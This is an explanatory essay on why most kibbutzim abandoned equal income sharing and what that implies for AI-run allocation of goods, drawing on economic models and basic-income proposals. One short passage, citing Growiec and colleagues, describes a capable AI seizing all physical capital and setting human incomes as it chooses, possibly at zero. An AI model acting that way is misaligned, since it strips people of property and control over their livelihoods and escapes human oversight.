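# The decline of equal sharing in kibbutzim and what it implies for AI-run allocation of goods

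## How kibbutzim shared income and what replaced it

Kibbutzim are voluntary communes in Israel. For most of the twentieth century, kibbutz members held all property in common, paid everything they earned into one pool and drew equal budgets from it. Ten men and two women set up the first kibbutz, Degania, in 1910 on leased land by the Sea of Galilee, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's kibbutzim adapt to war, privatization, and a changing future* (2026). Settlers founded most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. *Agricultural Cooperatives in Israel* (Kislev, 2015) lists the size of a kibbutz as 100 to 800 members. From the late 1990s, most kibbutzim stopped dividing income equally. Their members now keep most of their earnings, and an internal tax supports those who earn little or have retired. By the end of 2025, about one kibbutz in eight still divided income equally among all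 or some of its members.

If AI systems did most productive work and wholly or largely decided who received which goods, people would live on shares that did not depend on their own earnings. Kibbutz members, who were free to leave, lived that way for decades before most of them voted to stop. Whether the same thing could happen in an AI-run economy depends on what sustained equal sharing in the kibbutzim and what ended it.

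### Pooled pay, common property and free exit

Under equal sharing, all income went to the kibbutz treasury. A member who worked in the orchard or the kitchen received no wage, and a member with a job in town handed over the whole salary. The kibbutz used this money to run a communal dining hall, house its members, raise and teach their children, and supply clothes, travel and medical care, for a long time in kind rather than in cash. *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior and Free Market Norms* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022) quotes the by-laws, in which a kibbutz undertook to meet the economic, social, cultural, educational and personal needs of members and their dependants. This commitment to support any member in need is called mutual guarantee, and it can survive without equal pay.

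The movement's formula was "from each according to his abilities, to each according to his needs". This differs from equal division, since a sick member may need far more than a healthy one. Sharing was equal in the sense that what members received did not depend on what they earned or did.

Members did not own their homes. The by-laws forbade dividing the kibbutz's property among them, even if the kibbutz dissolved. Members could leave at any time, but those who did received only a modest payment and gave up any claim on the farm, the factory and the houses.

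Members governed the kibbutz by voting in a general meeting. Applicants lived there for a trial period of a year or two before members voted on admitting them. Switching to unequal pay required changing the articles of association. According to Abramitzky and colleagues, two-thirds of the members had to attend the meeting, and 75% of the votes had to be in favour. A kibbutz of 300 members therefore needed at least 200 present and 150 voting yes, which is half the membership. The Registrar of Cooperative Societies, a state official, then had to approve the new articles and in practice checked that they protected weaker members.

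Most kibbutzim belonged to one of two secular federations. Takam, with about 60% of all kibbutzim, was aligned with Mapai, the moderate labour party that governed Israel until 1977. Kibbutz Artzi, with about a third, had close ties to the socialist youth movement Hashomer Hatzair and the Marxist party Mapam, and it held more strictly to equality. The two have since merged into the Kibbutz Movement. A separate Religious Kibbutz Movement includes roughly 6% of kibbutzim.

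An economist would expect a community of this kind to break up. Abramitzky (2011), in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off*, sets out three reasons, and the terms for them recur throughout the literature:

- The participation constraint is the condition that each person must get at least their outside option, meaning what they could have by leaving, or they will leave.
- Adverse selection is the tendency of equal shares to attract low earners and lose high earners.
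- Free riding means contributing less because the reward does not depend on one's own contribution.

Equal sharing creates an incentive to free ride because members keep little of any extra income they earn. In a kibbutz of 300 members that shares income equally, someone who brings in an extra 300 shekels a month raises their own budget by one shekel.

Kibbutz membership nonetheless grew from the early 1950s until about 1990. Ideology and insurance both help explain this growth. The founders were young people with similar prospects who had arrived in a poor country with hardly any insurance market. In the early years, malaria could keep half of a kibbutz's workforce in bed on a given day. Nobody knew who would turn out strong or skilled, so a guaranteed equal share was valuable to the founders.

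### Debt, 1977 to 1996

In the 1970s and early 1980s, kibbutzim borrowed heavily to expand their factories and enlarge members' houses. The houses needed more room because parents wanted their children to sleep at home instead of in communal children's houses. Kibbutzim, and particularly their movements' central funds, also put some of the money into the stock market and lost large sums when Israeli bank shares collapsed in 1983.

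Inflation made the borrowing look cheap. Prices rose by 131% in 1980 and by about 374% in 1984, and many loans carried a fixed interest rate that was not linked to prices. If a kibbutz borrowed 100 shekels for a year at 150% interest, it owed 250 shekels at the end. If prices tripled over the year, those 250 shekels were worth only about 83 shekels at the prices when it borrowed, so it repaid less in real terms than it had received. If prices rose by only 20%, the same repayment was worth about 208.

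That reversal came in July 1985, when the government brought in a stabilisation programme that ended the high inflation and drove up interest rates. Businesses all over Israel were left with debts they could not repay. The kibbutzim were especially vulnerable because each had guaranteed the borrowing of its movement's funds and so, indirectly, the debts of every other kibbutz. The guarantees had reassured the banks, which also assumed that the state would step in as it had in earlier debt crises. But the labour parties had lost power to the right-wing Likud in 1977, and the new governments felt much less obligation to the kibbutzim. Who was to blame is still disputed. The banks blamed unprofitable investments and poor control of risk, while the kibbutzim blamed government policy and said that banks had inflated the debt by unlawful methods.

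The kibbutz movements, the banks and the Finance Ministry reached a settlement at the end of 1989. Its terms called for the banks to write off 2 billion shekels (in 1993 prices), the government to pay for a further 1.3 billion in write-offs, and the parties to reschedule another 6.7 billion over a long term at 4.5% interest. The settlement also cancelled the mutual guarantees, so a kibbutz in trouble could no longer draw on the credit of the others or put solvent ones at risk of failing with it.

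Many kibbutzim still could not pay. A supplementary agreement in 1996 set how much each kibbutz would repay over twenty years. It cancelled the rest outright for outlying kibbutzim, while those with valuable real estate had to give up land to the state in return. The movement also gave up a quarter of its stake in the food company Tnuva. When the last stage closed in 2010, write-offs totalled 19.5 billion shekels.

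A smaller group of kibbutzim had avoided heavy debt, and most of them kept equal sharing. Economists later treated the contrast between the two groups as a natural experiment. Living standards fell in the heavily indebted kibbutzim, while a high-tech boom in the mid-1990s raised what a skilled member could earn in the city. Private insurance, savings and pensions also made the protection a kibbutz offered less unusual. Kibbutz membership fell in the 1990s for the first time.

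Market-based pay spread from the late 1990s. Shlomo Getz, who headed the University of Haifa's kibbutz research institute, told The Jerusalem Post that the main cause was a move from collectivism to an "individualistic capitalistic ideology". Abramitzky and colleagues stress the debts, falling farm prices and the attraction of outside jobs. Timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The debts came due in the second half of the 1980s, yet by 1996 only four kibbutzim had adopted full differential pay and another six a partial form of it. That decade was long enough for beliefs to change too.

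### Pay after the reform

In a renewed kibbutz, the official name for the reformed type, members receive their own pay. For the members who work outside the kibbutz, about a quarter of the total, this is their salary. For those who work inside, the kibbutz sets a wage to match what non-kibbutz workers with similar occupations, education, skills and experience earn, according to Abramitzky and colleagues. The kibbutz then deducts a "kibbutz tax" from gross pay to fund a safety net for older members and very low earners. NBER's *Investment in Schooling Responds to Changes in Returns* describes equal sharing as an effective tax of 100% on higher earnings, and the kibbutz tax as much lower.

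About 80 kibbutzim used the combined model at some point before moving to full reform. It divided one part of the budget equally among members and another part according to their earnings.

A hypothetical kibbutz illustrates the differences. Half its working members earn 14,000 shekels a month and half earn 4,000. In this example, the combined model pools half of all pay, while the renewed kibbutz levies a flat 10% and tops up anyone left with less than 5,000. These rates are assumed for easy arithmetic, and the example leaves out national taxes and communal services.

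| Arrangement | High earner receives | Low earner receives | High earner keeps from an extra 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 9,000 | 9,000 | almost nothing |
| Combined model | 11,500 | 6,500 | a little over 500 |
| Renewed kibbutz | 12,600 | 5,000 | 900 |

In the combined model, the high earner keeps 7,000 shekels and the low earner 2,000, and each also gets 4,500 from the pooled half. In the renewed kibbutz, the high earner pays 1,400 in tax. The low earner pays 400, keeps 3,600 and receives a supplement of 1,400. After the supplement, 400 shekels of the pair's tax remain for pensions.

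Actual wage gaps could be narrower. The supplement to Abramitzky and Lavy's *How Responsive Is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistributive Policies* (2014) lists wages in one kibbutz, in 2010 shekels, for 102 working members. Before the reform, everyone's wage was 8,661 shekels a month. Afterwards, the average was 7,980 for members with a high-school education or less, 8,592 for those with college or other post-secondary education, 10,060 for those with a master's degree and 10,881 for the two with doctorates. The average across all 102 members is still exactly 8,661, so the table shows the same total wage bill divided in two ways. The least educated group lost about 8% on average, and members with a master's degree gained about 16%. Half of the least educated group earned 6,929 or less, a drop of at least a fifth. If the figures are wages before the kibbutz tax, as the matching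 totals suggest, the tax and the safety net would have softened those losses. This kibbutz may not be typical.

A newer arrangement, the intermediate kibbutz (*shizuri* in Hebrew, roughly "interwoven"), divides the members between two of the systems in the table above instead of dividing the budget. People who join now live under the rules of a renewed kibbutz, while veterans stay on equal shares unless they choose to switch.

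### The Ben-Rafael committee

By the end of the 1990s, the legal status of the reformed communities was unclear. Israeli regulations defined a kibbutz by common ownership and by equality in production, consumption and education, so a community that paid its managers more than its cooks might not qualify. Officials used this classification in decisions about land, planning, income tax, social services and school budgets.

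In 1999 members of Kibbutz Beit Oren petitioned the High Court of Justice for a new designation for their community. As Kennemer reported in The Jerusalem Post, the petition led to a public committee in 2002, which delivered its proposals in March 2004. The committee, led by the sociologist Eliezer Ben-Rafael, recommended widening the definition of a kibbutz to cover both a "collective kibbutz" and a "renewed kibbutz". The government did so in December 2005 by amending the *Cooperative Societies Regulations (Types of Societies)* (1995).

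The amended text keeps the old definition for the collective kibbutz. A renewed kibbutz must maintain mutual guarantee, and its articles must permit at least one of three departures from the old model:

- The kibbutz may divide budgets among members according to their contribution, position or seniority.
- It may transfer homes to individual members.
- It may give members shares in the means of production, but not in land, water or production quotas, and control must stay with the kibbutz.

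A kibbutz needs to meet only one of the three to count as renewed in law. One that transferred homes to its members but still paid everyone equally would qualify, so the legal category is a poor guide to pay. The definition of the renewed kibbutz also still includes "equality" in production, consumption and education, although it permits unequal budgets a few lines later.

Mutual guarantee became a requirement for every kibbutz. Ruthy Liraz, a lawyer at the registrar's office, told Kennemer that without it "a kibbutz may no longer call itself a kibbutz". The rules require a supplement for members who earn less than the minimum wage, a pension for those past retirement age, and help with dependants who have special needs. Machlis reported that the ministry then wrote to every kibbutz and gave each 30 days to say whether it was collective, renewed or urban. Urban kibbutzim are a small category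 of city communes that share their income. If a kibbutz did not apply within six months of the amendment taking effect, the registrar could decide for it.

### How many still share equally

Getz and his colleague Hana Goldemberg track the remaining collective kibbutzim for the Haifa institute. Their *Collective and Intermediate Kibbutzim* lists 26 collective and 7 intermediate kibbutzim at the end of 2025, together 12.5% of all kibbutzim. Their survey for the end of 2024 had 30 collective and 4 intermediate. The total fell by only one in a year, but the number of kibbutzim with equal sharing for everybody fell by four.

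Earlier figures appear to contradict one another. Abramitzky, using data Getz had collected, wrote that about 15% of kibbutzim kept full equal sharing in 2004. The survey in The Jerusalem Post found that 25% of kibbutzim were collective at the end of 2009, and the Jerusalem Institute, drawing on a Haifa survey, gave 29% in a profile based on data from 2013 and 2014. Taken as a trend, these figures would mean that the proportion of kibbutzim with equal sharing had nearly doubled.

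| Date | Figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 50% | Collective kibbutzim |
| 2004 | about 15% | Kibbutzim that reported full equal sharing, with no deviation |
| End of 2009 | 25%, plus 3% mixed | Collective kibbutzim, including some that paid extra for extra work |
| 2013–14 | 29% | Every kibbutz not classed as renewed |
| End of 2020 | 39 kibbutzim | Collective kibbutzim |
| End of 2024 | 34 kibbutzim, 13% | Collective and intermediate kibbutzim |
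| End of 2025 | 33 kibbutzim, 12.5% | Collective and intermediate kibbutzim |

The figures conflict mostly because they use different definitions. For the 2004 figure, kibbutzim rated their own degree of equality on a multi-step scale, and a kibbutz with even a small deviation fell outside the 15%. Getz's 2009 category was looser. Of the roughly 65 kibbutzim he classed as collective, 18 paid members for work beyond their regular jobs, and another five had given members partial ownership of some property. Excluding the 18 lowers the share from 25% to about 18%, and excluding the five as well lowers it to about 16%. The Jerusalem Institute's 29% comes from dividing kibbutzim into only two classes, cooperative and renewed, with no separate class for mixed ones. Adding Getz's 3% of mixed kibbutzim to his 25% gives a similar figure, 28%.

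The strict count for 2009 is slightly higher than the one for 2004, although it should be lower because several kibbutzim were switching to differential pay every year. The 2004 scale was probably even stricter. Nothing in these figures suggests that kibbutzim were going back to equal pay. The Haifa institute's recent series is the best guide to the direction of change because the same researchers apply nearly the same definition each year. Its count has fallen steadily from 41 kibbutzim at the end of 2019.

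The number will probably fall below 33, because four of these kibbutzim have already decided to become renewed kibbutzim and eight are discussing a change. In their survey for 2024, Getz and Goldemberg thought the intermediate form might last if members could move freely between the two statuses. A year later they described it as a long transition to the renewed kibbutz. New members can join only on the renewed terms, so the group on equal shares shrinks as the veterans age.

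The gap between the two secular movements has also closed. In 2004, Artzi kibbutzim were almost 20 percentage points more likely than Takam kibbutzim to have kept equal sharing. Now 11% of former Artzi kibbutzim and 12% of former Takam kibbutzim are collective or intermediate. Artzi's stronger socialist commitment seems to have delayed the change by some years but not prevented it. In the religious movement the share is 20%, but this represents only three kibbutzim.

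Even the 33 kibbutzim that still share income provide less for free than they used to. Getz and Goldemberg found that 21 of them charge for meals in the dining hall, 19 charge for electricity, and 25 let members buy a private car. Members still receive budgets that do not depend on their earnings, but they now choose how to spend more of that money.

### Recovery without equal pay

Kibbutzim have meanwhile recovered as communities. Padova (2026), in *The Share of Kibbutzim with Equity of More than 100 Million Shekels Has Almost Doubled*, reports figures that Nitzan Aviran, head of economics at the Religious Kibbutz Movement, presented in November 2026. The kibbutz population has nearly doubled since 2005. The share of kibbutzim with equity above 100 million shekels rose from 20% in 2009 to 39% in 2024, and most kibbutzim have very long waiting lists. In the Haifa surveys that the Jerusalem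 Institute cites, the share of members who often thought of leaving fell from 18% in 2002 to 7% in 2014. According to Walla's *The Sword and the Sickle, 2026 Version* (2026), the movement has decided to found new kibbutzim after 40 years without founding any.

Kibbutz population figures include residents who are not members. Many kibbutzim have added neighbourhoods for outsiders who buy a house but take no part in the common economy, and some of the population growth has come from these neighbourhoods.

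How much of the recovery the pay reform caused is also uncertain. Getz told The Jerusalem Post that his institute had found no economic or demographic gain in the kibbutzim that switched, and that the change did not keep members from leaving. He was speaking only a few years after most of the reforms. Abramitzky and colleagues compared kibbutzim that reformed at different dates and concluded that the reform raised living standards and the work ethic. Their evidence comes from surveys of members from 1993 to 2011 rather than company accounts or migration records. Debt relief and Israel's general economic growth came in the same period and would have helped even without the reform.

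The sociologist Avi Shnider, who edited a special journal issue on the subject, gave The Jerusalem Post another explanation in 2026. He said researchers had judged kibbutzim by their organisation, such as whether salaries were equal and whether the dining hall was open, and by that measure most of the old kibbutz had gone. But members still lived close together and helped one another. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, kibbutzim quickly organised evacuation and aid for their own people, although most of them had given up equal pay years before.

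## What AI-run allocation after scarcity would mean

Kibbutz members began sharing equally when they were poor, whereas predictions about an AI economy usually assume plenty. How far the kibbutz experience applies depends on what would still be scarce in such an economy, and on whether AI systems would only make the goods or also allocate them. AI-run allocation here means that AI systems decide, or largely decide, who receives which goods.

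### Free goods and scarce goods

"Post-scarcity" popularly means a world where machines can make plenty of whatever people need and everyone can have it free. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) links the idea's influence in Silicon Valley to science fiction such as *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. In June 2026, Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, predicted that AI and robots would "run out of things to do for humans" and that money would "stop being relevant" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future*). He expects output to grow faster than the money supply, so that prices keep falling until nobody needs a currency.

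Economists call a good scarce if its price is above zero, however plentiful it is. Tap water is plentiful in rich countries but still scarce in this sense, because supplying it uses pipes and energy that could serve other purposes. Korinek expects such trade-offs to remain after AI can do all human work. A general fall in money prices would not remove them, because they depend on the price of one good relative to another. If a flat costs as much as ten robots today and a hundred robots later, housing has become ten times more expensive relative to robots, even if both prices have fallen in dollars. Korinek thinks housing, energy and food could become more expensive relative to computers, robots and human labour.

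A good can also be free without being abundant. When kibbutzim were poor, they still served free meals in their dining halls and paid for them from the common pool.

To work out what would stay scarce, Korinek separates things that machines can reproduce from things they cannot. Computer chips belong with the reproducible goods. An advanced Nvidia chip cost about $60,000 in 2024, and Korinek was certain that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years. Several other things would remain limited:

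- Land is fixed in quantity, although taller buildings can make better use of it.
- Energy and raw materials are limited at any given time, although new technology such as nuclear fusion could extend the supply.
- Original artworks and historical objects cannot be multiplied. A near-perfect copy of the Mona Lisa does not satisfy someone who wants the original.
- Patents and copyright make ideas scarce by law, even though one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Governments could relax this kind of scarcity.
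- Some people will want a human therapist, childminder, athlete or priest even if a machine performs as well.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) adds human attention, trusted institutions, ecosystem capacity and positional goods, which are valuable because other people lack them. Robots could build everyone a larger house, but only one household can have the largest. All these things make up remaining scarcity, which is what not everyone can have even when most goods are cheap.

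### How cheap production can raise rents

A scarcity rent is the income that owners of an asset receive because nobody can make more of it. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) derives the conditions under which such rents rise as other goods become cheap, although people often assume that they must.

Song's model contains an automated good, a fixed good such as land, and a general resource. People can consume the general resource directly or use it to make the automated good. If people share the same relative taste for land and the general resource, then

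total rent on land = (β/γ) × (M − qX).

M is the total amount of the general resource. Each automated good takes q units of that resource to produce, so producing X of them uses qX. The weights β and γ measure how much people value land and the general resource. People split what they have left after buying automated goods between land and the general resource in the ratio β to γ. They must directly consume the remaining M − qX of the general resource, so they spend β/γ times that amount on land.

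Suppose M is 100 and the two weights are equal. People buy 60 automated goods at a cost of 1 each, which leaves 40 units of the resource, so the rent on land is also 40. Machines then become six times as productive, and the cost of each automated good falls to one sixth.

| Automated goods bought after the change | Resource used to make them | Total rent on land |
|---|---|---|
| 60, as before | 10 | 90 |
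| 360 | 60 | 40 |
| 480 | 80 | 20 |

If people buy no more than before, they use the resources that automation frees to bid for land, and the rent more than doubles. If demand grows more than sixfold, automated production absorbs more of the resource than it did at the old cost, and the rent falls. The outcome depends on how quickly extra units lose value to someone who already has many. People can eat only so much, so cheap food would probably push rents up. Cheap computing could lower them if people keep finding new uses for it. The food and computing examples are guesses, because Song's simulations test the theory and do not forecast any real economy.

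Song counts a good as abundant only when total spending on it, qX, shrinks towards zero. A low price is not enough, because people may respond by buying far more.

In the model, with equal weights, the share of land each person uses is the average of their share of land ownership and their share of the purchasing power that remains from other sources after buying automated goods. Suppose 100 people receive the same dividend and buy the same automated goods, but one of them owns all the land. That person uses 50.5% of it, and each of the others uses 0.5%. If all 100 owned the land equally, each would use 1%. Equal dividends therefore do not give people equal access to what is still scarce. A collective kibbutz combined equal budgets with common ownership of its houses and farm.

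However, spreading land ownership does not always reduce inequality. In one of Song's simulations, dividing the land equally halved the inequality of access when the people with the most money had also owned the most land. When the people with the least money had owned the most land, dividing it equally created inequality where there had been none.

Computing power is harder to classify than land. Song finds that the rent on a fixed stock of chips can shrink almost to nothing if technical progress lets them do more work while demand for that work stays the same, but that the rent persists if demand keeps reaching a hard limit on what the chips can deliver. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect nearly all income to go eventually to physical capital, including computers and robots, once AI can perform every essential task.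 In their model, output keeps growing and always needs more hardware, so hardware remains the bottleneck. The disagreement is over whether demand for what machines do has a limit.

### AI that produces and AI that divides

A factory run entirely by robots can sell its products in an ordinary shop. The goods would then go to whoever bought them, and no AI system would have to judge what anybody needed.

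This separation has a general basis in the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which holds that markets can produce any efficient allocation if the government first redistributes what people own. An allocation is efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier 2026) sets out the theorem's conditions, one of which is that the cost per unit does not keep falling as production grows. AI may break that condition. Growiec and colleagues point out that advanced models are very expensive to train but can then run on any suitable hardware, which favours a few dominant firms. Markets could still distribute the output, but these firms could keep prices well above cost.

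*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) studies an economy in which human labour contributes nothing to production and people differ only in the capital they own. If the government gives everyone's welfare equal weight, the best outcome is equal consumption. The government can get as close to this as it likes by taxing consumption at a very high rate and paying the revenue back in equal transfers.

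In a simplified example without saving, two people have 90 and 10 units of income from capital, and the tax is added to the price of whatever they buy.

| Tax on consumption | Richer person consumes | Poorer person consumes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 |
| 100% | 70 | 30 |
| 900% | 54 | 46 |
| 9,900% | 50.4 | 49.6 |

At 100%, the two consume 100 units between them and pay 100 units in tax, so each receives a transfer of 50. The richer person then has 140 to spend and can buy 70 units at the doubled price. The poorer person has 60 and can buy 30.

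Such rates would not discourage work in Korinek and Lockwood's labourless economy, because nobody there has a job. In an economy that depended on work they would be ruinous, because they would create the same incentive to free ride as equal sharing in a kibbutz. A constant tax on consumption does not discourage saving either, because it leaves the choice between spending now and spending later unchanged. In practice, evasion and home production would limit the tax. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that a government unable to raise the consumption tax far enough should also tax income from capital.

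Taxes on pay would raise little revenue by then. Most modern states rely heavily on taxing wages, as the renewed kibbutz does. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can collect from labour, as a share of output, is (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when the tax on it rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output when capital receives a third of all income, but less than 10% when it receives nine tenths. A safety net on the renewed kibbutz's model would therefore lose its funding as machines replaced workers.

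Land rents are a better source of revenue, because taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. Korinek and Lockwood expect such taxes to become more valuable as labour's share falls. They also consider a later stage in which AI systems use a growing part of output for their own purposes. A tax on human consumption would not cover that part, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%.

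None of this requires AI to decide who gets what, but it can be hard to separate producing goods from dividing them. Perrier warns that advanced AI systems could change what people want in ways that prices don't reflect. An AI shopping assistant might steer millions of purchases without formal authority over them. AI could also make more detailed sharing rules possible. In standard tax theory, governments cannot observe how much each person is able to earn, and Korinek and Lockwood suggest that this limit may matter less with transformative AI.

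A government could give AI more or less authority over how goods are divided. A system that calculates payments under a formula set by parliament does clerical work. The term "AI-run allocation" fits only when the system has real power over what people receive, because it assesses each household's needs or chooses the formula. Researchers have so far tried AI-designed sharing rules in small experimental games.

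### The main proposals

In a post of 16 April 2026, quoted in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Musk called for "universal high income via checks issued by the Federal government". He again predicted an age of abundance and universal high income at the White House in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*. Musk gave no amount and named no tax in the April post. He claimed that the cheques would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase output by far more than the money supply grew. *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* calls this possible but wishful thinking. Even if average prices did fall, land could still become more expensive, as Song's model shows. The plan also fits badly with Musk's prediction that money will become irrelevant, since a cheque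 is useful only while some things still have a price.

*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour would probably make long-term income support necessary for many workers. He suggested that taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Fortune she worried that the winners might not agree to pay once they knew who they were.

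Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used to favour a basic income but now prefers ownership. In 2024 he suggested a "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a slice of a future AI model's computing power to use, resell or donate to research. People would "own like part of the productivity", Business Insider quoted him as saying in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. He has since asked for "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", in an interview quoted in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026). A share in everything AI produced could still be worth a great deal even if progress made computing power so plentiful that its rent disappeared and a slice of it was worth little.

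Economists call the broader idea universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues see an advantage over cash, because a stake in all capital grows with the economy, whereas a government has to keep raising a cash payment, and the owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for slower increases. They also argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, or the reduction in inequality would disappear. Altman's slice of compute might meet this condition if people could resell only each month's computing power, since they would still receive the next month's. If they could sell the entitlement itself, those who did would have no stake left.

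Equal ownership of all capital would produce what the writer Aaron Bastani called "fully automated luxury communism". Growiec and colleagues note that a 100% tax on capital income, paid out equally, would give everyone the same income as equal ownership. But under the tax, a small group would still own the machines, so the two systems would differ in who controls AI capital.

A less sweeping option is to guarantee certain services and leave the rest to markets. Knight cites Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, on using wealth taxes to pay for childcare, elder care and healthcare. Song compares providing services directly with giving people cash of the same value. Cash leaves recipients at least as well off by their own judgement, because they can buy the same services or something they prefer. But if the aim is for everyone to receive a minimum amount of care, providing it directly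 costs least, because some people would spend the cash on other things.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose moving further away from markets because, they argue, markets give goods to people who can pay and respond to wants shaped by advertising. Critics of central planning have long argued that no planner could do the necessary calculations for a whole economy. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do almost any intellectual task a person can, might remove this obstacle and understand people's needs better than present institutions do. Governments could then provide universal public services according to need. AI tools would draw up policy options, and citizens would debate them and decide by direct vote.

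More computing power would not settle who gets the best land. People might all need housing, but they cannot all live by the sea. Song considers giving everyone points that they could spend on a publicly owned good in fixed supply but could not trade. With equal points, a keen gardener and someone who never goes outside would get the same amount of land, and they could not make a trade that left both better off. Markets would allow that trade but would also favour whoever started with more money.

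Full planning by AI, in which the system both chooses the allocation rule and applies it, appears in this literature mainly as fiction or as a warning. In the Culture novels that Musk cites, superintelligent machines look after people. Growiec and colleagues warn of a sufficiently capable AI that ignores human property rights, takes control of all physical capital and sets people's incomes as it chooses, possibly at zero. A society could in principle adopt AI planning willingly, with safeguards, but it would still give the AI the choice of rule, which the other proposals leave to people.

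### Where the proposals resemble a kibbutz

The table compares the proposals with the two main types of kibbutz. The proposals' advocates say little about opting out, so most entries in the last column are inferences from how each arrangement would work.

| Arrangement | Who owns the productive assets | Who sets the rule | The rule | What AI decides about shares | Can a person opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
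| Universal high income | Mostly private owners | Government | Cash for everyone, spent in markets | Nothing | From the payment, but not from the taxes |
| Universal basic capital | Everyone, through equal stakes, alongside private owners | Government | Equal return on each stake | Nothing | Only by giving up the stake, if it cannot be sold |
| Guaranteed services plus markets | Mostly private owners | Government | A minimum for all, with markets above it | Nothing, unless it assesses eligibility | Can buy services privately, but still pays the taxes |
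| Services by need | Commons, cooperatives or non-profit bodies | Citizens, by direct vote | Need | Drafts options and may assess needs | Not specified |
| Full planning by AI | The AI, or the public in name | The AI | Whatever the AI chooses | Everything | Only if the AI permits it |
| Collective kibbutz | Members jointly | General meeting | Budgets independent of earnings | Nothing | Yes, by leaving without a share of the property |
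| Renewed kibbutz | Mostly the kibbutz, sometimes with shares for members | General meeting, within state rules | Own pay, less a tax for the safety net | Nothing | Yes, by leaving |

Universal high income would resemble equal sharing in that the federal payment would not depend on what a person earned. But the assets would stay in private hands, and recipients would have no say in running them, unlike kibbutz members, who have a vote on the farm and the factory.

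Universal basic capital with stakes that nobody can sell is the closest match to collective kibbutz property, since kibbutz members can't sell their part either. Altman's version would be less like a kibbutz if people could cash in their shares.

The plan of O'Neill and colleagues comes closest to the kibbutz in how it divides goods and who decides. It relies on services in kind, allocates them by need and leaves the final decision to a vote. But an AI system would have to assess the needs of millions of people, far more than lived in any kibbutz, and would need a substitute for much of what kibbutz neighbours knew about each other.

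A system that guaranteed certain services and left everything else to markets would look more like a renewed kibbutz, but once wages had shrunk, its funding would have to come from capital, land or consumption.

Kibbutz members were also expected to contribute according to their abilities, but most cash proposals drop this requirement. O'Neill and colleagues would partly restore it through guaranteed jobs in fields such as mental health support and environmental restoration. They prefer this to a basic income, which they fear would leave a "meaning vacuum". Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier work that supports tying payments to work only if work has benefits that people don't take into account, such as social contact or political stability. Otherwise, people are better off if they are free to choose whether to work.

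Kibbutz members could vote to change their own sharing rules, so the kibbutzim have no counterpart to full planning by AI. People living under an AI planner could change the rules only if they had kept the power to overrule it.

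## Common wealth and the limit on equal shares

Kibbutzim that were wealthier after the debt crisis were more likely to keep equal sharing. Abramitzky (2008), in *The Limits of Equality*, attributes this to common wealth, meaning the assets that a kibbutz owns jointly and that members give up if they leave. An engineer might earn more in Tel Aviv but would lose the house, the communal meals and the benefit of the factory's profits. An engineer who values these more than the extra pay has good reason to stay and share.

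### Insurance that people can leave

Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, a draft of the same paper, sets this out as a small mathematical model. People start out alike. Each owns assets worth K and has an even chance of becoming a high earner, who brings in H, or a low earner, who brings in L. Events then happen in this order:

1. The kibbutz offers one payment to future high earners, cH, and another to future low earners, cL.
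2. People decide whether to join before they know what they will earn. Those who join hand over their K for good.
3. Each member finds out whether they are a high or a low earner.
4. Members either stay and receive their payment, or leave and live on their own earnings without any of K.

Two conditions limit what the kibbutz can offer. Under the budget constraint, the average payment cannot exceed average earnings plus common wealth per head:

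(cH + cL)/2 ≤ (H + L)/2 + K.

The participation constraint here means that cH ≥ H and cL ≥ L.

The kibbutz chooses the payments that are best for a member who does not yet know which type they will be. People in the model dislike risk, because an extra shekel is worth less to them the more they already have, so they would like the two payments to be equal. Equal sharing gives everyone (H + L)/2 + K. Low earners gain from this and stay. High earners stay only if

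(H + L)/2 + K ≥ H, which is the same as K ≥ (H − L)/2.

The right-hand side is the amount each high earner gives to a low earner when members pool their earnings. Equal sharing holds only if common wealth per head is at least as large as this transfer.

Suppose H is 100 and L is 40, so the threshold is 30. If K is 40, equal sharing gives everyone 110. A high earner who left would have only 100, so nobody leaves. If K is 20, equal sharing would give everyone 90, and the high earners would leave. To keep them, the kibbutz has to pay each of them 100. A high earner and a low earner together have 180 to divide (100 and 40 in earnings, plus twice 20), which leaves 80 for the low earner. Paying high earners more than 100 would only widen the gap, since they are already willing to stay.

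| Common wealth per head (K) | High earner receives | Low earner receives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 30 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

Below the threshold, each extra unit of K narrows the gap by two units. High earners already receive exactly what they could get outside, so all the extra wealth goes to the low earners, who make up half the members.

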